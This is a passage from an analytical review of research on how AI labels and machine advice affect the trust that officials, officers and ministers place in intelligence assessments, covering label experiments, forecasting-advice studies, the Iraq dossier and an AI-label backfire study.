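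Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a message built on evidence and logic is credible whoever wrote it, which is another reason to expect a small loss for texts like these. A reader can weigh the case for paying college athletes without knowing anything about its author. But a key judgement in intelligence often rests on a secret source, which leaves a minister with few reasons to weigh, so the minister must rely largely on the reputation of the people who produced it. A label that affects that reputation could matter more in an intelligence assessment than it did in these messages.

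### What changes when the reader has to act?

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis of earlier studies that distinguishes bystanders, who judge advice without having to act on it, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content, but decision-makers generally preferred human advice. In the summary's example, people rate an AI's health plan as highly as a human's but are more likely to adopt the human's.

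This seems to reverse the earlier pattern, but much of the conflict disappears when persuasion is separated from action. If the label lowers ratings but not persuasion, bystanders should show the penalty and decision-makers should not. However, the Americans who moved a slider from 50 to 60 had changed their opinion about college athletes without having to act on it. In the meta-analysis's terms they were probably bystanders, for whom it would predict a null result.

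The small penalties in ratings are harder to explain, since Sun's and Wang's participants were bystanders too. One possible explanation is that many of the pooled studies compared texts that people and machines had actually written. If the machine's text was better, its quality would offset some of the penalty from its label, as it did in the health survey. The meta-analysis also averages over many tasks, and an average near zero can result from small effects in opposite directions.

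The finding about decision-makers is more worrying for intelligence. A foreign secretary uses intelligence to make decisions, such as whether to expel diplomats, so experiments on opinions may understate how much an AI label would affect her. In the meta-analysis, the preference for human advice weakens when a decision feels distant, for instance because it has little personal relevance. A decision about a foreign garrison has little to do with a minister's private life but could affect her career, so it is hard to say whether her preference would weaken. The preference could also be reasonable, since someone who acts on advice may want an adviser who can answer questions and take responsibility if the decision turns out badly.

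### What would "AI-enriched" convey?

All these results depend on what readers think the label means. Altay and Gilardi (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, showed that people distrust headlines labelled "AI-generated" even when the headlines are true or a person wrote them. They think this happens because readers take the label to mean full automation. If so, readers would distrust a headline that a reporter wrote and AI only tidied as much as one written entirely by AI.

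Merle, Schneider and Krueger compared three wordings in *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026). Their 415 American participants read a short story about a fashion trend, attributed either to Reuters or to a company blog and marked as "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated". They rated its credibility from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.03 for "influenced", 4.41 for "assisted" and 3.85 for "generated". The gap between the highest and lowest averages is about a fifth of the scale's range, several times the effect of adding a label in the British experiment.

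The word alone may not explain the effect. A footnote explained what each term meant, so participants may have been making a sensible judgement about how much of the work people had done. The researchers also excluded 85 of their 500 participants, mostly because they couldn't correctly recall the label. Readers who skim labels in real life would presumably react less. And since no group read the story without a label, the experiment can't show whether "influenced" itself lowers trust. Merle and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gilardi and others that found no difference in persuasion or perceived accuracy between AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written texts.

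No one appears to have tested the label "AI-enriched". In ordinary English, to enrich something is to improve it, so the term implies that AI made the product better. It also suggests that AI added to something that already existed, such as an analyst's draft. A reader who understood it that way might react much as Merle's participants did to "influenced". But the CETaS definition also covers intelligence that comes wholly from a model, and readers could give such a report the credit they give to human work with a little machine help. Other readers may notice only "AI" and assume full automation, as Altay and Gilardi's participants did. They might then rate a month of analysis lower because one source went through translation software.

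Mentioning human involvement in the label may not restore trust either. Glessmer (2025), in a blog post on teaching and AI, quotes a study by Shekar and colleagues on medical advice. Participants trusted answers more when they were attributed to doctors, but did not rate answers significantly higher when they were labelled as the work of a doctor assisted by AI.

An experiment on "AI-enriched" would be fairly easy to run. Officials would read the same assessment marked as "AI-enriched" or "AI-generated", with a plain statement such as "software translated the intercepted call", or with no mark at all. Researchers would ask them how likely they thought the judgement was to be right and what they believed the AI had done. Without an answer to the last question, a fall in trust would be impossible to interpret, because it might be a fair response to what readers thought the label meant. (How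 much detail such a statement should give is a separate question, and experiments on news readers have begun to address it.)

### How far this applies to officials

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public reading about policy, health or fashion. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) studied a somewhat more professional audience, 69 readers with expertise in machine learning who judged abstracts of research papers. These readers couldn't reliably tell which abstracts a language model had written. Their beliefs about the author still affected how clear and credible they found the text, and they tended to prefer what they thought was human work. Expertise evidently doesn't make readers indifferent to authorship. An official who reads an unmarked paper may also be guessing whether AI wrote it.

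Officials also know who sends them their intelligence. Long (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,500 American adults saw real social media posts from a familiar government source, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Disclosing AI use lowered the credibility of the posts and trust in the agency. Credibility fell further when the disclosure came only after people had read the posts, but disclosure at the outset reduced how much they learned from the message. Long presented these results on a conference poster whose summary gives no effect sizes. In the fashion experiment, Reuters kept its advantage over the blog, and the choice of label made no significant difference to trust in either. The two findings are compatible because everyone in the fashion experiment saw some disclosure. Admitting to any use of AI may lower trust in a source, and the exact degree of use may matter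 less.

A health agency's social media posts are still very different from an assessment by the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The people who saw the posts had no decision to make, no stated probability to interpret and no analyst to call. Ministers have all three, and they read the same organisation's papers week after week. They might stop noticing a label that appeared on every paper, or come to associate it with the one paper that proved wrong. An experiment in which people read a labelled text once can't show which would happen.

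## Do officials and officers discount advice from machines?

American national security professionals relied less than members of the public did on forecasts they believed came from an algorithm, and their own forecasts were less accurate as a result. But they also gave little weight to the same forecasts when they believed people had made them, so they seem to have been reluctant to take advice from any source.

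That result comes from a single experiment in 2016. Researchers have since asked senior officers what kinds of military AI they would trust and put officials through simulated crises involving AI. These participants resemble readers of intelligence more closely than online survey respondents do, but none of them read an intelligence assessment with an AI label.

### How seventy professionals used a forecast

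In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) recruited 70 national security professionals through a US government employee who sent the survey to email lists in the field. Most worked for the government as staff or contractors. Their average age was 46, and all but three were men. For comparison, the study also recruited 301 members of the public through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

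All participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a North American or European government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and the United Kingdom formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. Logg and colleagues showed everyone the same numbers but told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The forecasts came from a public forecasting tournament.

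Logg and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official first puts the chance of Tesla reaching its target at 70 per cent. She then sees advice that puts it at 20 per cent, and revises her answer to 60 per cent. She has moved 10 points out of a possible 50, so her weight of advice is 20 per cent. Ignoring the advice would give a weight of 0 per cent, and adopting it completely would give 100 per cent.

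Someone who hears an estimate from one other person, chosen at random, should generally move their own estimate about halfway towards it, because averaging two estimates cancels some of the errors in each. In earlier research, people typically moved only 30 to 35 per cent of the way.

The public relied more on the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. In a separate experiment, 202 people who had only the photograph gave advice a weight of 45 per cent when it came from an algorithm and 30 per cent when it came from other people. The professionals gave both sources less than the 30 per cent that is usual in such research. Because they discounted human advice too, they lacked the public's algorithm appreciation but did not show algorithm aversion.

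The evidence that professionals took less advice overall is strong (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in a thousand tries). The evidence that the source of the advice mattered less to them than to the public is weaker (p = 0.025) and is based on the 61 professionals who completed every task.

Overconfidence is a plausible reason for discounting advice from both people and machines. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), based on about 2,000 national security officials, describes their intuitions as "overwhelmingly overconfident". People who overrate their own estimates will give too little weight to advice from any source.

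Another experiment by Logg and colleagues shows how people's confidence in their own judgement can look like distrust of machines. They asked 403 members of the public whose estimate should determine a cash bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88 per cent of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate, but by only 66 per cent when the alternative was their own. The algorithm was the same and people were about equally confident in it in both cases, but they had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger. A foreign secretary who has dealt with a region for twenty years may dismiss a model's forecast for the same reason. To tell whether this is algorithm aversion, someone would also have to check how she treats the ambassador's forecast.

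### What did the discounting cost?

Logg and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors in the probabilities given to an event happening and not happening. Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Tesla delivered 76,230 cars, so the event did not happen, and the official who ended at 60 per cent would score 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. She would have scored about 0.41 if she had moved halfway to the advice, to 45 per cent, and 0.08 if she had adopted it fully.

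The professionals were about as accurate as the public when advice was labelled as human, but less accurate when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues attribute this gap to the professionals discounting the algorithm's advice.

That loss is less certain than it sounds because it is based on three forecasts, and the advice was much better for some than for others.

| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
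|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars | 20% | Did not happen | 0.08 |
| UK formally begins to leave the EU | 54% | Happened | 0.42 |
| Sanctions over a cyber attack | 12% | Happened | 1.55 |

The advice scored 0.68 on average, while answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.50. The event in the sanctions question happened two days before the deadline, so anyone whose initial estimate was above 12 per cent did better by ignoring the advice. The professionals' judgement might have looked better with a different set of three questions.

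How much weight an official should give a model's advice depends on how accurate the model is compared with her. Suppose they each estimate the number of troops at a garrison, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let A be the official's average squared error and B the model's. If she gives the model's estimate a weight of w and her own a weight of 1 − w, her expected squared error is (1 − w)²A + w²B, which is smallest when w = A/(A + B).

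If the official's and the model's estimates are equally accurate, the best weight to give the model's is 50 per cent, and an official who gives it only 20 per cent ends up with 36 per cent more squared error than necessary. If the model's squared error is half the official's, the best weight rises to 67 per cent, and a weight of 20 per cent produces roughly twice the squared error of the best weight. A weight of 20 per cent is right only when the model's squared error is four times the official's. A fixed discount adds more avoidable error as models improve. The gain from using the model's advice is smaller if it is based on the same reports the official has read, because the two estimates will then share many mistakes.

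How much harm discounting machine advice does in intelligence today depends on the kind of forecast. Discounting a model's warning of a surprise attack may still be sensible, because Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy reported in 2025 that models had trouble with unforeseen flashpoints, but an official who learned that habit in 2025 would need to revisit it as the systems improve. Logg's result can't be used to measure the current harm, because the forecasts attributed to an "algorithm" came from a tournament of human forecasters, not a language model.

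Even people who like algorithms may use them too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 members of the public that an algorithm's estimate was based on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave that estimate a weight of 34 per cent. They should have adopted it outright, because an average of 314 guesses is much better than one guess.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 intelligence professionals and national security officials about why American agencies had made so little use of prediction markets and similar platforms, which often forecast better than traditional analysis. The three main barriers that emerged were bureaucratic politics, ignorance of what the platforms could do and decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates. Decision-makers who aren't interested in such estimates won't care much which machine produced them. One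 hypothesis was that analysts and decision-makers don't like to rely on algorithms they don't fully understand, but this was not among the main barriers.

### Which military AI would senior officers trust?

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that trust in AI among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges depended heavily on what the technology was for and what happened when the army used it. The military draws its generals and admirals from the ranks of these officers. Lushenko surveyed them in October 2023 with a conjoint experiment, in which people rate several invented options whose features vary randomly and independently, so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature contributes to the rating.

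The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. Lushenko varied nine features:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose
- the precision
- the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- who regulated the technology
- which other country had adopted it

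Each officer rated nine versions on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Version | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intelligence collection | 0.68 |
| Purpose | Protection | 0.66 |
| Precision | Moderate | 0.59 |
| Precision | Substantial | 0.62 |
| Precision | Maximum | 0.70 |
| Autonomy | Full | 0.59 |
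| Autonomy | Shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Civilian casualties | Highest level | 0.47 |
| Regulation | International | 0.67 |
| Regulation | American | 0.66 |

Trust was about 0.07 higher for intelligence collection than for strikes, or slightly more than a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. On that scale, 0.68 is about 3.7, between neutral and "trust". Raising precision from moderate to maximum increased trust by a little less than half a point. The officers liked full autonomy least when the purpose was a strike. Trust did not clearly vary with the platform or with which other country had adopted the technology, even if that country was China.

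Civilian casualties affected trust nearly three times as much as precision did. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of casualties than at the lowest. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the expectation that it will perform reliably, but officers who rate a system lower because more civilians die must also be judging which harms are acceptable. The sixteen British officials who would investigate on the basis of a classifier's output, but would not take high-stakes action on it, may have been making a similar judgement.

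The figure of 0.68 for intelligence collection is the closest to the subject here, but the officers rated a hypothetical military technology used in battle rather than a report, and collecting intelligence is different from judging what it means. The random design also produced some strange combinations, such as Lushenko's example of a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. The average for intelligence collection includes similar cases, so officers might trust an ordinary AI-assisted report more than 0.68 suggests. The survey also had no human alternative for comparison. An officer who gives an AI system 0.68 might give a human source 0.60 or 0.90, and only the 0.90 would be a sign of discounting.

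Lushenko argues that his results contradict the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers say they would distinguish good systems from bad ones. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI would be a big part of the future. An officer could hold both views and still act on every AI report he received. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that come with a real crisis.

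### How do professionals behave when AI enters a crisis?

Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals for *Bolts from the blue*, an article in the journal *International Relations*. Some participants had no AI, some had AI as a decision-support tool, and some faced a crisis in which AI had authority to make decisions itself. According to VCU's Wilder School of government, when AI was in charge, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis.

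AI-enriched intelligence is closer to the tactical aid, since the minister still decides. If the finding also applies to this kind of intelligence, ministers may act no differently when AI has contributed to an assessment. That would be reassuring only if the AI's contribution deserved the same treatment as any other. Participants who carried on as normal may have relied on the AI about as much as they should have, or they may have paid too little attention to where the information came from.

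The hesitation in the other version isn't good evidence of discounting either. People who have lost control of a decision have reason to want more information, however reliable they think the machine is. Whyte attributes the hesitation to simultaneous uncertainty about what new technology can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. He concludes that familiarity with the technology will not be enough to remove this uncertainty.

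Whyte found similar caution when the AI belonged to the enemy. According to the VCU Wilder School, nearly 700 homeland security or emergency management workers in the US and three European countries dealt with a foreign government's interference in an election. (The abstract of Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem*, describes the participants as coming from across the United States.) The attackers were human hackers, hackers with some AI help, or a "strategic" AI program that ran the whole operation. Participants who faced the strategic AI doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence.

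A small group of participants, who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely, did the opposite. They took risks and acted against their training. They were reacting to an enemy's AI rather than an adviser, so this is little evidence of how people treat AI-enriched reports, but it does show that an average can hide opposite reactions. In a meeting of eight ministers, one person with unusual beliefs about AI could matter more than the average of the other seven.

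Whyte's older article, *Learning to trust Skynet* (2023), bears more directly on what readers do with a report. It describes two experiments on cyber conflict that examined how decision-makers respond to AI in the decision process. Technical expertise helped them judge whether an input was useful and credible. When they believed a human was involved, even alongside AI, expertise helped less and they became willing to act on less information.

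"AI-enriched" usually implies that a human was involved. In the garrison example, a minister may ask fewer questions because an analyst wrote the paper, though that analyst never heard the original call and couldn't have spotted a mistranslation. In the medical experiment that Glessmer quoted, mentioning a doctor did not significantly raise trust. But that experiment asked people to rate their trust, while Whyte's result concerns how much people need to know before they act. Naming a human could therefore stop people from asking questions even if it doesn't change their trust ratings.

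### Would policymakers choose AI over experts?

*Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli, 2025), a plan registered by Italian researchers in July 2025, describes an experiment in which policymakers must choose what to commission. The registration contains no results, so it doesn't yet show what policymakers prefer, but the design is useful because it puts a price on the preference.

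Participants imagine that they have three months to write a policy proposal and need a summary of the scientific evidence. They make eight choices, each between two summaries that differ in price, delivery time and method of production. Experts write some summaries, generative AI writes others, and experts review AI-written text in the rest. An AI summary costs €250 to €2,000 and arrives within two weeks, sometimes in a day. An expert summary costs €1,000 to €4,000 and takes two weeks to two months. The researchers planned to contact 13,000 policymakers and hoped for 1,000 to 1,300 responses.

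Suppose policymakers were equally likely to choose an expert's summary at €2,000 and an AI's at €500, with the same delivery date. Expert authorship would then be worth €1,500 to them. That figure is more informative than a rating on a five-point scale, because people can say they trust experts more without giving anything up.

The researchers also planned to tell half of the participants that the AI had been validated for accuracy by comparing its output with that of human experts. The other half would choose among summaries from a generic model. Senior British officials in the CETaS exercise asked for similar assurance, and this experiment could show whether, and how much, it affects choices.

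It would not show what policymakers do with a summary once they have it. They choose between descriptions without reading the text, so a policymaker could pay extra for the expert's version and then never use it. Ministers also seldom choose whether an analyst or a model writes the next day's briefing, and instead read what the agencies send.

### Does stated trust predict reliance?

The studies measured different things, and only Logg and colleagues compared the same advice from a machine and from people.

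| Study | Participants | What researchers recorded | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | 70 US national security professionals | Movement towards advice | Identical advice, labelled as from people |
| Lushenko | US war-college officers | Ratings of trust in a hypothetical technology | None |
| Whyte, *Bolts from the blue* | Military and policy professionals | Behaviour in a simulated crisis | A crisis without AI |
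| Bazzoli | Italian policymakers (planned) | Choices between summaries | A summary by experts |

Research on forecasting gives good reason to measure people's preference for advice separately from their use of it. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in one study they preferred a combination of the two. These preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets suggest that some contradictions in earlier research could have arisen because some researchers asked people which advice they preferred while others measured their use of it.

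If that is also true of officials, Lushenko's ratings can't predict how far an officer would move towards a machine's forecast, and Logg's professionals might have given algorithms high marks in a survey. Soldiers can also disregard a tool without forming any opinion of it. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes realistic simulations in which participants made decisions about lethal force with an AI decision-support system available. The results suggested that users might not even consider the system's advice, although most researchers assume they will.

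### Do stakes, role and accountability explain the differences?

Professionals can discount advice even when little is at stake. Those in Logg's study stood to gain only extra entries in a raffle for an iPad, and they still gave little weight to advice. Stakes probably explain part of the caution in other studies, since Lushenko's officers reacted strongly to casualties and Whyte's participants hesitated when the AI could act by itself. But people want more evidence from any source when a mistake would be serious. To learn whether high stakes make people discount machine advice more than human advice, researchers would have to raise the stakes for both and see whether the difference in the weight people give them grows.

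A person's role may matter more. The professionals made forecasts at work more often than the public did, and Logg and colleagues interpret the professionals' discounting of advice as an effect of expertise. The two groups also differed in sex, age and employer, so it is hard to attribute the difference to expertise alone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public of similar age and education, but cadets have little of the experience that might lead a senior official to discount advice.

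Logg and colleagues asked everyone for an estimate before showing them the advice, so everyone had a position to defend. A minister, by contrast, often opens her pack with no view on whether a second brigade will reach the garrison. She has no estimate of her own to prefer to the assessment, and may simply adopt its "likely". The professionals' behaviour is a better guide to how a minister treats advice on subjects where she already has firm opinions, such as the intentions of a leader she has met several times.

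Accountability is harder to assess because none of the studies of officials varied it. The best evidence comes from accounting. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla compared operating decisions with reporting decisions, in which people feel more pressure to justify their judgement to an evaluator. They also varied whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm, and whether participants saw the adviser's accuracy rate. Seeing a high but imperfect rate made people rely more on a human adviser. It increased reliance on an algorithm less, especially in reporting decisions. The researchers had predicted this because people punish algorithms more than humans for errors.

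Ministers have to justify their decisions to Parliament and sometimes, years later, to an inquiry. If they respond as the participants in the accounting experiment did, learning of a 95% accuracy rate would increase their reliance on a translation model less than on a human linguist. But accountability could also make ministers rely more on a model, because ignoring its warning would be hard to defend at an inquiry if the warning was on record and proved right.

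Official approval might change that calculation without making the model more accurate. Among Lushenko's officers, those who supported congressional authorisation for the use of AI trusted it more, although the evidence is weak (p < 0.10). Lushenko suggests that approval by political authorities may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. An accredited model could protect a minister in the same way, and she might rely on it more because she would no longer bear sole responsibility.

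## Can machine involvement give a judgement more authority than it deserves?

A judgement has false authority when readers give it extra weight because its origin seems technical, rather than because of its evidence. Machine involvement could plausibly have this effect in several ways, but few researchers have looked for it among policymakers. The best-documented British case of intelligence that carried too much weight, the 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons, did not involve AI.

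### Four routes to false authority

The first way this can happen is that readers mistake a score for a measurement. For example, a model might rate the hostility of a foreign leader's speeches out of ten, with an average of 6.1 in March and 7.4 in April. A minister who sees these figures on a chart may read them like temperatures on a thermometer. But the model has only compared the leader's wording with speeches that people had previously labelled hostile or friendly. Different labellers would have produced different scores. A software update in April could also have raised the score, even if the leader had said the same things in both months.

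Caveats can also drop out as a finding moves upwards. Suppose a linguist notes that the translation software handles a dialect badly. The analyst shortens this to "some uncertainty over translation", and the key judgement at the top of the paper leaves it out. A private secretary's covering note repeats only the key judgement, and an adviser paraphrases the note on the way into a meeting. If a caveat has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of these four steps, it reaches the minister 41 per cent of the time. A language model that writes one of the summaries can lose the caveat too, and the summary will read just as fluently without it. In the ship incident that CNN reported, an analyst used AI to format a chatbot's mistaken finding as a standard intelligence report. Readers may have assumed from the format that the finding had been through checks that nobody had made.

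Readers may also assume that a machine has no opinions or has seen everything. For example, an official might ask whether any reporting contradicts the view that a ceasefire will hold, and the search tool might find none. This is reassuring only if the tool could search all the reporting. Agencies restrict their most sensitive reports to a few named readers, so a contradictory report may be in a file the tool can't open. A desk officer with the same access would miss it too, but the official might think to ask her what she couldn't see.

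Finally, an early machine finding can act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it. Automated alerts are likely to reach a minister before a committee's assessment does. If the assessment relies on the same alert, she may count the alert twice. Say she starts with a 20 per cent estimate that an attack is coming, and the alert is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Her odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43 per cent. The next day she reads the assessment and takes it for independent confirmation, so she triples her odds again to 9:4, or 69 per cent. On the Probability Yardstick, she has moved from "realistic possibility" to "likely" without any new evidence.

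### How the Iraq dossier lost its caveats

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction to support its case for stronger action. The dossier drew mainly on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). It included a claim that Iraq could deploy some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order. No such weapons had been found by July 2004, when a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, published its review of the intelligence.

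The Butler Review found that the Iraq dossier may have left readers with the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence behind the judgments than was the case" (PBS, 2004). Tony Blair, the Prime Minister, may have reinforced this impression by using the words "extensive, detailed and authoritative" in the House of Commons. In fact, MI6 had no agents with first-hand knowledge of Iraq's nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes, so most of the reports behind the assessments involved inference. Some information came from agents with no track record, according to RFE/RL (2004), and MI6 had not scrutinised its human sources properly, according to the Arms Control Association.

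The Joint Intelligence Committee had warnings about these limits. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), the review called it "a serious weakness" that the dossier did not make them clear enough. The 45-minute claim appeared without its context and, the newspaper says, gave the false impression that Saddam Hussein could fire long-range chemical and biological weapons in that time. The review concluded that the claim was unclear and should not have appeared in that form. Forty-five minutes sounds like a measured time, so the figure probably suggested better evidence than there was.

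The Butler review cleared Blair of deliberately trying to mislead, although Salon's *The devil's in the detail* (2004) emphasises how far his conclusions went beyond what the intelligence services were saying. Caveats can evidently disappear without anyone planning to remove them. Politics still mattered, since the review said pressure to produce analysis supporting the government's policy had put a "strain" on the intelligence community.

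The dossier is an imperfect guide to how ministers read intelligence, because it was written for Parliament and the public, while ministers could see the committee's own assessments. An article for openDemocracy argues that non-specialists find it hard to understand the limits of an intelligence assessment, which would apply to some ministers too. It also points out that the dossier's unqualified statements would have remained questionable even if troops had found weapons, so even a correct judgement can have false authority.

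The dossier provides a baseline for assessing the effect of AI. A minister who overrates a judgement from a model might have overrated the same judgement from a secret agent, so a fair test has to compare her response to each source.

### Do exact figures make officials bolder?

American intelligence agencies have long worried that numbers make their judgements look too scientific. A 2007 national estimate avoided numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) calls this the "illusions of rigor" argument and tests it on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges. Most were officers at about the rank of colonel or lieutenant colonel, and a quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

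The officials read about proposals such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Half saw the intelligence analysts' probabilities in words, such as "very likely", and half saw the same probabilities as percentages, such as 80 per cent. They rated their support for acting and for waiting until they had more information on seven-point scales. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, officials who saw percentages should have supported acting more or waiting less.

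Neither happened. Among the 208 officials who read all three scenarios, percentages lowered support by an average of 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Friedman and colleagues' figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.2, so any emboldening effect was probably small. Support did fall significantly, by 0.92 points, when the chance of finding the hostages was 65 per cent. One significant result among nine comparisons might be luck, but the other 199 officials saw only that version, and their support fell by 0.81 points while their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

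Percentages made people more cautious, perhaps because some readers took "likely" to mean more than 65 per cent. Confusion seems a less probable explanation, since people who saw numbers were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions.

In a second experiment, officials estimated probabilities themselves, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. More worryingly, those who had to answer in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of terms, especially if they were poor forecasters. Friedman and colleagues had suggested a reason in advance. Someone who is nearly sure may start at 100 per cent and come down only to 95, whereas someone choosing a term might pick "very likely", which on the American scale extends down to 80 per cent.

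Numerical precision made officials overconfident when they produced estimates but not, on this evidence, when they read them. The danger is therefore greater for an analyst drafting a judgement, or a minister offering her own figure in a meeting, than for someone reading an estimate. This overconfidence may be fairly easy to reduce, because *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports that two minutes of training significantly improved officials' judgements of probability.

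These results weaken the case for the score-as-measurement route, but they don't rule it out. The experiment presented its percentages as the estimates of intelligence analysts. Readers might find a figure of 80 per cent more objective if they were told that a model had calculated it from satellite images. The percentages also referred directly to the question the officials had to decide, such as whether the hostages were in the building. A hostility score or a classifier's confidence doesn't directly answer such a question, so it is easier to misread. Researchers could test whether the source matters by keeping the figure the same and varying whether it is attributed to analysts or a model.

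### Do people believe a machine mainly when it agrees with them?

If algorithms had general authority, people would follow them even when other evidence contradicted them. To test this in the public sector, researchers showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other information about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the study found no sign of automation bias.

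The researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits existing beliefs is called selective adherence. It was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's, so participants gave the algorithm no special authority for being a machine, but using an algorithm didn't protect the teacher from prejudice either.

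A further round tested Dutch civil servants, who are more like the readers of intelligence. The researchers again found no evidence of automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and the researchers suspect this made them more alert to the problem. If so, a public failure can change how officials treat algorithms, at least for a while.

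Other Dutch officials did behave selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime, and they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. Relying on intuition could have helped the officers catch some of the system's mistakes, but it could also have led them to reject good advice when their intuition was wrong. Because the advice always came from an AI system, the experiment can't show whether they would have treated a colleague's advice differently.

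The sixteen British officials who disliked models that people can't interpret might have felt more comfortable with a model whose output came with an explanation, but the explanation might not have changed their minds about an unwelcome conclusion.

Unlike police officers and civil servants, who make many small, similar decisions, a foreign secretary makes a few unusual ones. She also has more opportunity to use a finding to persuade other people. If she already believes that a foreign government is planning a coup, a model's agreement may barely increase her confidence, but she can then present her belief to Cabinet as the conclusion of an independent technical system. Her colleagues may not know that she ignored the same system last month when it disagreed with her. None of these experiments included a second audience like the Cabinet, so they can't show how much authority a finding gains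 when a senior person repeats only the findings that support her view.

### Can an AI label make a false claim more believable?

Reports in 2026 that AI labels can backfire trace back to an experiment in *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026). Lin and Zhang recruited 433 people in China between March and May 2024. Each participant read eight posts about food safety or disease prevention, four true and four false, in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all the posts from articles on an official site that debunks scientific rumours.

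The survey software randomly chose which posts carried a red label at the top reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5. The label lowered the credibility of true posts and raised that of false ones, the opposite of what Lin and Zhang expected. They had thought it would make people more careful. The table, calculated from their published estimates, gives each rating relative to that of a labelled true post.

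| | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 |

The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.71. Readers rated true posts 0.84 points higher than false ones without the label, but rated the two about the same with it. Losing this distinction is more troubling than either change alone, because a reader who gives everything slightly too much or too little credit can still tell good information from bad.

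Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective and therefore check an AI's factual claims less carefully. They also think official optimism about technology in China may have strengthened this tendency. Either idea could be right, but the experiment didn't test them. The label's wording may instead explain the result. Participants knew that some of the posts were false and were presumably looking for clues. "Was detected" implies that somebody had examined the post, and a few readers may have concluded it had passed a check. An "AI-enriched" label on an assessment wouldn't carry the same implication.

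The result is surprising enough to need replication. It conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's finding that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated whether or not the headlines are true. It also depends on only four false posts, and the effect varied between topics. For the posts about food, the label raised the credibility of false claims by 1.05 points among people with average attitudes to AI. This is well above the overall figure, so the effect must have been much smaller for the posts about disease. Lin and Zhang also removed usernames and pictures, which left the label as almost the only information about the source, whereas a minister knows who sent her a paper.

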